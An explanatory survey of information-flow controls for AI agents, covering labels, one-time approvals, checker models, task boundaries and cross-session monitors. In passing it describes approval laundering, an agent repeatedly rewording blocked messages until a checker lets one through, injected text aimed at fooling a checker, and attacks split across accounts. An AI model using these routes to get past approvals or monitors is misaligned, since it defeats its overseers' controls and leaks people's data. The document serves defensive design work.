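Cleaning the text changes only the trust field. The secrecy field returns to Public only if the runtime removes the secret or an operator authorises its release. If the runtime had used a single scale from "clean" to "dangerous", it could have classified the report as safe to send after removing the invisible characters, even though the password was still in it.

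Hegelich and colleagues reduce the two fields to one scale for a quick check of single calls, with Sensitive above Untrusted. A report that is both appears only as Sensitive, so the scale can't show how far to trust the text once the password is removed. The runtime needs both fields to determine that, and it keeps them for each file.

The developers tested the design on 12 harmless coding workflows and 12 five-stage attacks. A yes/no taint rejected 10 of the harmless workflows. The runtime with two fields rejected none and blocked every attack. The developers wrote these cases themselves. Their design also has more levels of trust than a yes/no taint, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of using separate fields.

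*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents that handle labelled data, makes the same separation. In one example, endorsing a secret password leaves it secret. In another, a program endorses a value while untrusted data controls what the program does next, and the value stays untrusted, so a web page doesn't become trusted when its own text leads an agent to endorse it.

### Approving one message

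*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) limits an approval to one message by tying it to the sending process, the recipient, the versions and labels of the source data, and a deadline. The approval also contains a digest of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The runtime uses up the approval when it sends the message, and the labels on the source data don't change.

If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the runtime treats the release as used and doesn't resend automatically, so one approval can't produce two messages. Permanently lowering the label on stored data requires a separate administrative permission, which the agent's standard memory tools can't request. Permission to send secret data doesn't make untrusted data trusted.

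These details matter because an agent may ask for one action and carry out another. Hossain and colleagues cite research on this problem, known as approval laundering. If the manager approves "an email to the accountant", the text can still change after the manager has read it, whereas an approval tied to a digest of the email is no longer valid if the text changes.

Each approval in *APPA* also covers one exact call and doesn't change the state. The approver may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. After a refusal, *APPA* lists ways to proceed, which can include a one-time approval.

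Across three models, *APPA* reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with between 64.2% and 91% of tasks completed. In comparison runs without effective enforcement, between 30% and 69% of attacks succeeded. However, the runs repeat only 44 task designs, and the developers leave to future research the problem of approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests start approving them without looking.

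### Releasing a salary total once

Suppose a company asks an agent to write an internal report from the salaries of 40 employees and to tell its outside accountant the total. The task could go like this:

1. The agent reads the salary table. The state rises to Confidential and stays Trusted, because the company's own staff wrote the table.
2. The agent writes the internal report, and the runtime labels it Confidential.
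3. The agent tries to email the total to the accountant. The runtime refuses and lists a one-time release as a way forward.
4. A reviewed program adds up the salaries and puts the result, 2,416,300, into a fixed sentence. This message is still Confidential.
5. The payroll manager sees the whole message, its source, the accountant's address and the reason for sending it, and approves one delivery within the next hour.
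6. The runtime checks that the message, the recipient and the salary table haven't changed. It sends the message and marks the release as used.
7. The agent tries to send the same total to a second address. The runtime refuses, because the state is still Confidential and no release covers the new recipient.

In step 4, a program calculates the total instead of the model, so that the message can't contain anything else. If the model wrote the email, it might add that one director earns a quarter of the total. The program can also refuse to add up very small groups, because if only two people were in the table, either could subtract their own salary from the total and find the other's.

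The approval would need more care if the agent had also read an email from a stranger, because that email might have prompted the request for a release. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions a rule that would help by permitting exceptions to secrecy only in a trusted context, where the company can assume they are intentional. Here the runtime could instead ignore the address the agent proposed and ask the payroll manager to choose the recipient from the company's own list of accountants.

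### Asking a separate model to check the output

People can't review every message, so some systems use another model as the reviewer. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which protects private records held by a personal agent. The runtime tracks which protected records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write to an unfamiliar recipient, the runtime sends those records and the proposed text to a separate model, which returns only SAFE or BLOCKED.

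This checker has no access to the agent's conversation, so friendly or misleading exchanges with the agent can't influence it directly. It can also recognise a paraphrase, because it compares the text with the full records. In tests with eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

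Shim and colleagues prove that no information from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The protection therefore still depends on the checker's accuracy. They also exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider. An agent that has followed injected instructions might include text in its output meant to mislead the checker, and their tests don't show how often that would work.

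The checker has a narrower job than the payroll manager. It is instructed to block anything derived from a protected record, so it should block the salary total, which comes entirely from protected records. A model can judge whether a message reveals something about the salaries, but the company has to decide whether the accountant may know it. FlowSeal handles such cases by separately asking the owner for consent.

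That consent may be too broad. After the owner agrees to share certain records, FlowSeal moves the recipient to the trusted group, and its rules always permit messages to trusted recipients. Under the written rule, consent to share one total would let the agent send the accountant every salary. FlowSeal also stores a list of permitted recipients for each record, so the software may be stricter than the rule. Tying consent to a single message, as Zhang does, avoids the problem.

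### How exceptions can add up to a reset

A release that leaves the state unchanged can undo its protection if releases become routine. The log would still show Confidential, but outbound calls would go through as if the state were Public.

Approval fatigue is the most likely cause. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents mostly rely on asking the user for approval repeatedly, and that the only alternative is often a model that reviews requests with little or no user control. Many products also offer an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this reduces prompts but silently widens what the agent may do. In the salary task, pressing the button once for emails to the accountant would remove the restriction on every later email to that address.

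A prompt can also fail because it doesn't show what the person needs to know. Of the 290 reports of file problems in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects. For instance, someone who approves running a setup script also approves whatever code it contains. A useful release request shows the full message, where its contents came from and who will receive it.

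A runtime shouldn't treat a long series of approvals as a reason to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If the runtime learned to approve such requests automatically, the agent would in effect lower its risk state by behaving well. A better way to reduce requests is to confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits, and ask only when an action would reach outside it. Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

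Automated checkers don't get tired, but an agent can try them many times. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some excessive actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. Agents also look for another route after a refusal. If a checker wrongly passes 2% of leaking messages, and an agent rewrites a blocked message 30 times, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, assuming independent errors. The runtime should count refusals for the same data and recipient and set a latch after the first few, so that only a person can reopen the route.

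Repeated partial releases are harder to notice because each decision may be correct on its own. Suppose the payroll manager approves releasing the total pay for all 40 employees, and a colleague later approves releasing the total for the 39 who remain after someone leaves. If the totals are 2,416,300 and 2,354,300, and nobody else's pay has changed, subtracting one from the other shows that the person who left earned 62,000, even though neither message contains anyone's salary.

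The same problem affects the yes/no answers that FIDES can release. One answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 well-chosen answers can identify one number among 2²⁰ (1,048,576), which is enough to find any salary below a million to the nearest whole unit of currency.

The runtime can limit this by keeping a second, permanent record of what it has already released from each source. The manager would then see the earlier total before approving another. For yes/no answers, a running count with a fixed limit per source would work, because repetition does increase the harm in this case. The runtime has to keep this record after the task ends, since someone could request the second total in a new task.

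## Deciding where a task begins and ends

A monotone risk state protects nothing after its task ends. Suppose an agent reads the customer emails, saves notes in a shared folder and finishes. The next day, someone asks an agent to send the notes to the outside consultant. The new task starts at Public, so the outcome depends on whether the notes still have a label:

| Step | State if the notes have no label | State if the notes kept their label |
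|---|---|---|
| Task 1 reads the customer emails | Confidential | Confidential |
| Task 1 saves the notes | Confidential | Confidential |
| Task 2 starts | Public | Public |
| Task 2 opens the notes | Public | Confidential |
| Task 2 tries to email the notes outside | Allowed | Refused |

In the middle column, neither task breaks a rule, but the customer data still gets out. This can happen without an attacker, because people often finish a job in more than one sitting.

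Companies still need task boundaries because without them, one read of confidential data would restrict an agent permanently. Resetting at boundaries also reduced false alarms in the ChainCaps tests.

### When a reset is safe

The proof for a single task requires the starting state to be at least as high as anything already in the context. It also requires that no label understate an item's sensitivity. Both requirements apply again when a new task starts, and the old task matters only through what survives from it. The runtime may therefore reset the state only when everything the state accounts for is gone or carries its own label. The new task starts at

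s(0) = join of the labels of the new request and of everything still in the context

A weaker rule would not be enough, because if the new task can still reach an item whose label is too low, the agent can read that item and send it out while the risk level stays low.

| What may survive | What the runtime should do at the boundary |
|---|---|
| The conversation, including any summary of it | Delete it, or start the new task at its level |
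| Files, database entries and saved memories | Keep their labels, or delete them |
| Access tokens and accounts | Revoke them, or keep the restrictions on their use |
| Scheduled jobs and child agents still running | Stop them, or keep them under the old state |

Some of the ways information passes between sessions are easy to miss. Azarafrooz (2026) points out in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that a database row, a scheduler's queue or a program setting can carry it, often with no record of where it came from.

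An agent may also finish a task with more access than it had at the start. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that acquire credentials, accounts and computing services as they work. Its system quarantines each new resource until it checks what the resource permits. In tests, it accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A secrecy label on text isn't enough for such resources, because if the first task put customer data in an online folder, a later task with the same account could share the folder without ever reading its contents. The runtime would have to treat sharing as an outbound call that sends everything in the folder.

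The runtime or a person has to declare the boundary between tasks, because an agent that could declare a new task could lower its own risk level. A change of subject doesn't start a new task. If a user types "now for something else" in the same chat, any customer emails the agent read earlier are still in the context.

### Splitting a long job into sessions

Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting a workflow into shorter chains of tools when long chains cause too many conflicts. DSCC then combines and approves each chain's policies separately. This lets agents do more, but it is safe only if the secrecy level carries over from one chain to the next.

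DSCC's formula for a session's secrecy level has a place for the earlier level:

C = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ)

C₁ to Cₙ are the levels of the session's tools. C₀ is the starting classification, the level of the data that enters the session. Suppose a company stores the customer emails as files and splits the job in two. The first session has the file reader and the file writer, both Confidential. The second has only the cloud upload tool, which is Public. DSCC would reject all three tools in one session, but after the split the result depends on C₀:

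- if C₀ keeps its default value of Public, the second session's level is Public and DSCC approves it;
- if C₀ is Confidential, the second session's level is Confidential, and DSCC rejects it because it includes an outbound tool.

In the first case, a correct label on the notes might not prevent the leak, because DSCC's runtime guards check the ban on transmission, not the level.

The best value for C₀ is the level that the first session actually reached. If the agent opened only public files, the first session can pass the level Public to the next one, and the upload can go ahead. Splitting the task helps here because DSCC would have rejected the single session.

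The published algorithm has no starting value for the ban on transmission, so if the first session read an Internal document with a ban, C₀ would carry over the level but not the ban. The boundary controls in the published catalogue would still stop the second session, but a company without them would also have to carry over the ban.

### Passing the state between parent and child agents

A child agent creates a boundary inside a task. As with the separate branches in *APPA*, the child must start with the parent's state, or at least with the labels of everything it receives, and the parent must take on the labels of anything it accepts back.

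Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, deal with changes that happen while several agents are already working. Suppose agent A delegates work to B, B delegates part of it to C, and C may read and write a protected record. A monitor then reports that A may be compromised. C's credentials are still valid, but its instructions may now come from an attacker. Agent-ZTA recalculates what C may do:

E = D ∩ M ∩ K

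D is the set of actions delegated to C. M is what the current mode of this branch of work allows. The mode can be normal, restricted or a minimal "jail" mode. K is what the company's policy allows, given the reported condition of C and the relevant agents above it. In Khan and Syed's example, C can still read the record but can no longer write to it.

Restrictions also travel upward. If C reads malicious content, the runtime marks the parts of A's and B's work that depend on C. It doesn't treat the rest of their work as compromised, and agents in unrelated branches continue as before. If a required report on an agent's condition is missing or out of date, the runtime denies the request by default.

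When a parent agent reads a confidential file, a child that is already running has received nothing from it, so the runtime can wait and attach the secrecy label to the parent's next message. Waiting can be too late for a trust label, because the parent may have sent the child harmful instructions before anyone noticed the problem.

Agent-ZTA follows the record of who delegated work to whom. Two branches may share a folder without a delegation link between them, so the files still need their own labels. Agent-ZTA also makes monotonicity optional, so a branch can regain permissions after a recovery, though never beyond D. Restoring permissions is reasonable when a suspected compromise proves false, but a secrecy field in the same record must not be lowered at the same time. The paper gives worked examples rather than measurements, and it relies on outside monitors to detect compromises.

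### One risk budget for the whole tree

Letting child agents inherit their parent's history preserves that history but doesn't limit how many children may take risky actions. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, which gives a whole tree of agents one risk budget that descendants can't copy.

Suppose a company accepts a 5% chance that a job causes a specified harm. Before an agent takes an action that could cause it, a program outside the agents sets an upper limit on the probability and subtracts that limit from the job's 5% budget. If each action uses one percentage point, the whole tree of agents can take five such actions, however many agents it contains. If ten child agents each had their own 5% budget and used all of it, the chance of at least one harm could be as high as 50%, or about 40% if the harms were independent.

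Let Hᵢ be the event that action *i* causes the harm, let aᵢ be the charge for that action, and let δ be the budget. Wang requires that

P(Hᵢ | everything known before action i) ≤ aᵢ

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … ≤ δ

The chance of at least one harm is then no more than δ. The proof adds the separate probabilities, which can overstate the total risk but never understate it. The bound therefore holds even if the agents' failures are related.

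The first condition is hard to meet because a risk estimate can be accurate across all proposed actions but too low for the approved ones. In Wang's example, half of the proposed actions are harmless and the other half each have a risk of 2*r*, so an estimate of *r* for every action is correct on average. But if a parent requests approval only for the dangerous half, each approved action has twice the estimated risk. Five approved actions counted at one percentage point each would then have a summed risk of ten points.

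Agents that work only in a sandbox, where outside controls make the harm impossible, add no risk. Wang simulated a parent agent that chooses the best of several drafts and acts on it. Counting the risk of every draft limited the parent to five drafts, whereas counting only the chosen draft's risk made 14 the best number and raised the average value of the result by 5.75%. All of Wang's results come from calculations and simulations, not from real agents.

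The calculations also show why the right to act should spread slowly. Suppose each agent with this right passes it to *R* children on average, and each such agent has a 0.5% chance of causing the harm:

| R | Chance of harm anywhere in the tree |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% |

When *R* is below 1, the expected number of agents with the right to act is 1/(1 − *R*). For an *R* of 0.6, this is 2.5, and 2.5 × 0.5% is 1.25%, close to the 1.23% in the table. When *R* is above 1, the tree can grow forever, and making each agent safer barely helps. With an *R* of 1.4, reducing each agent's risk to 0.001% still leaves a 51.10% chance of harm. Real trees eventually stop growing, so the exact figures would not apply to them.

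The amount spent from the budget is itself a running total that can only rise, but it covers only one job. Ten jobs have ten budgets, and their risks add up as they did for the ten children. The budget also doesn't record what data an agent holds, so it can't replace a secrecy label.

### Saved memories

Many agents save facts and preferences for later sessions, so something an agent read in one task can influence another months later. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats as trusted only what the user typed and the exact values that a person or a checking model has confirmed. Anything else from websites, files and other tools remains untrusted in later sessions. Summarizing or rewriting untrusted memories doesn't make them trusted.

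Like FIDES, PerMIT hides untrusted text from the main model and lets a second model without tools read it. Before the agent uses a saved value in a sensitive tool, a confirmation screen shows the value, its source and the user's original instruction. A proof checked in Lean shows that every argument reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or confirmed for that tool. No attack on PerMIT succeeded in Trojan Hippo, a benchmark where content saved in one session causes harm in a later one.

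Once someone has confirmed a value for a tool, the agent can also reuse it with that tool in any later task, for any purpose. This is riskier because PerMIT's labels describe trust, not secrecy. Suppose the user once confirmed the consultant's address for the email tool and, in a later task, types a colleague's salary. Both values count as trusted, so PerMIT's rules would let the agent email the salary to the consultant without asking. Each memory therefore also needs a secrecy label, and each approval for secret data should cover only one message.

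PerMIT also has a shared memory, where an item becomes available to everyone after enough users have confirmed it. Each identity can confirm an item only once, so the protection depends on how many identities one attacker can control.

### Separate permissions for reading and sending

A company can also divide work between separate leases. A lease is a permission that states an agent's goal, which resources it may use, and what kinds of action it may take and how many. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proves that, under its assumptions, an agent's actions never go beyond what the user granted, even if its tools or memory change.

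The paper acknowledges that the proof does not cover information passing between actions. If one lease permits reading the customer emails and another permits writing to the consultant, two actions can each stay within their lease but together reveal the emails to the consultant. The paper's requirement that every action rely on a single lease doesn't prevent this, because each of the two actions meets it. The paper concludes that confidentiality also needs information-flow labels.

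The risk state should therefore belong to the context and the data rather than to the lease. The emails are still in the model's context when a lease ends or a new one begins, so the risk state has to persist. The paper also does not resolve how to withdraw permissions across generations of self-modifying agents.

Permissions should end with the task. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) ties each lease to one task and cancels the lease if the task changes or the risk increases. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), a lease covers only the current task, and the agent uses it up by acting on it.

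Records of what an agent has already used should last longer than a single task. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a ledger that stores each authorisation and links it to the user's decision. If the agent asks again from a new session, the ledger returns the existing record instead of a fresh allowance. The record of released salary totals should work the same way. If the runtime stores it with the salary table, it will find the record whenever a later task requests a total.

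### Looking for harm across sessions

Labels can't help when every session handles harmless data and the harm appears only when the sessions are combined. For these cases, a company needs a monitor that compares sessions. Azarafrooz built the CSTM-Bench benchmark to test such monitors. It has two versions, each with 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless scenarios, and 14 harmless scenarios that resemble attacks, such as a long series of routine approvals. For the harder version, a language model reworded suspicious sessions to make them look acceptable when read alone.

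Azarafrooz tested three monitors. All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but each gave it different material to read:

| What the monitor read | Attacks detected, first version | Attacks detected, harder version | False alarms, ordinary scenarios | False alarms, attack-like scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log of all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
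| A selection of up to 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full log did worse than the selection, though it contained more information. It filled at most 14.8% of the model's context window, so the model received all of it. Azarafrooz concludes that the harmless material diluted the signs of an attack. This result is another reason to keep a compact record instead of asking a model to reread everything.

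The benchmark is too small to rank the monitors reliably. In the harder version, the 95% interval is about 54% to 86% for the selection and 32% to 68% for the full log. The scenarios are synthetic, all the monitors used models from one company, and Azarafrooz did not tune their instructions. The full-log monitor produces its result only after every session has ended. The score for the selection measures whether the monitor recognised an attack, but not whether it did so in time.

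### Looking for harm across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied harmful work that someone has divided among several user accounts. Their monitor works while requests are arriving:

1. A language model scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system places the request in a cluster with similar requests from all accounts.
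3. If the request scores highly, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a model reviews the most suspicious ones together.
4. The system then allows or refuses the current request.

Brown and colleagues mixed cybersecurity attacks into 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as detected if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

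| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, stricter | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts, stricter | 85.0% | 4.30% |

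Comparing accounts helped at every setting, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. The false alarms would still be a serious problem for a large service. One of the paper's examples has 27,200 harmless conversations. About 400 of them would contain a wrong refusal at a false alarm rate of 1.47%, and about 1,170 at 4.30%.

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. They found that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms, and that related requests sometimes ended up in different clusters. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response, but they conclude that the monitor helps with distributed misuse but does not solve it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports the more general conclusion that no such monitor can link activity it cannot attribute to a common actor.

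### What a wider scope costs

Monitoring across accounts requires storing and comparing text from many people who have done nothing wrong. Requiring stronger proof of identity would make accounts easier to link, but Sun and colleagues note that this reduces users' privacy and access. Someone without accepted identity documents, for instance, might be unable to use the service.

False links are another problem. Sun and colleagues warn that merging unrelated users' requests can make harmless activity look harmful and lead to wrong refusals. For example, two payroll clerks at different companies may ask nearly the same questions in the same week. A monitor that groups requests by similarity could put their requests in one cluster and count one clerk's odd request against the other.

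Label creep can also restrict a person indefinitely if their state doesn't reset when a task ends. Suppose a company keeps one monotone state per employee, and each task has a 5% chance of reading something Confidential. After 50 tasks, the chance that the employee's state has reached Confidential is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Once it has, the runtime would refuse that employee's outbound calls even in tasks that use only public data.

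It is therefore better to attach secrecy and trust labels to data and contexts than to people. A label on the customer emails restricts every task that opens them, whoever starts it, and requires no profile of anyone. Records about people are harder to avoid when the concern is repeated suspicious behaviour. Inside a company, the runtime can usually identify which employee started each task, so it can connect that person's tasks without comparing everyone's text. These records contain guesses, so their entries should expire, as they do in *OpenClaw PRISM*. Employees should also be able to see and challenge their records, and a person should review any high score before it leads to a lasting restriction.
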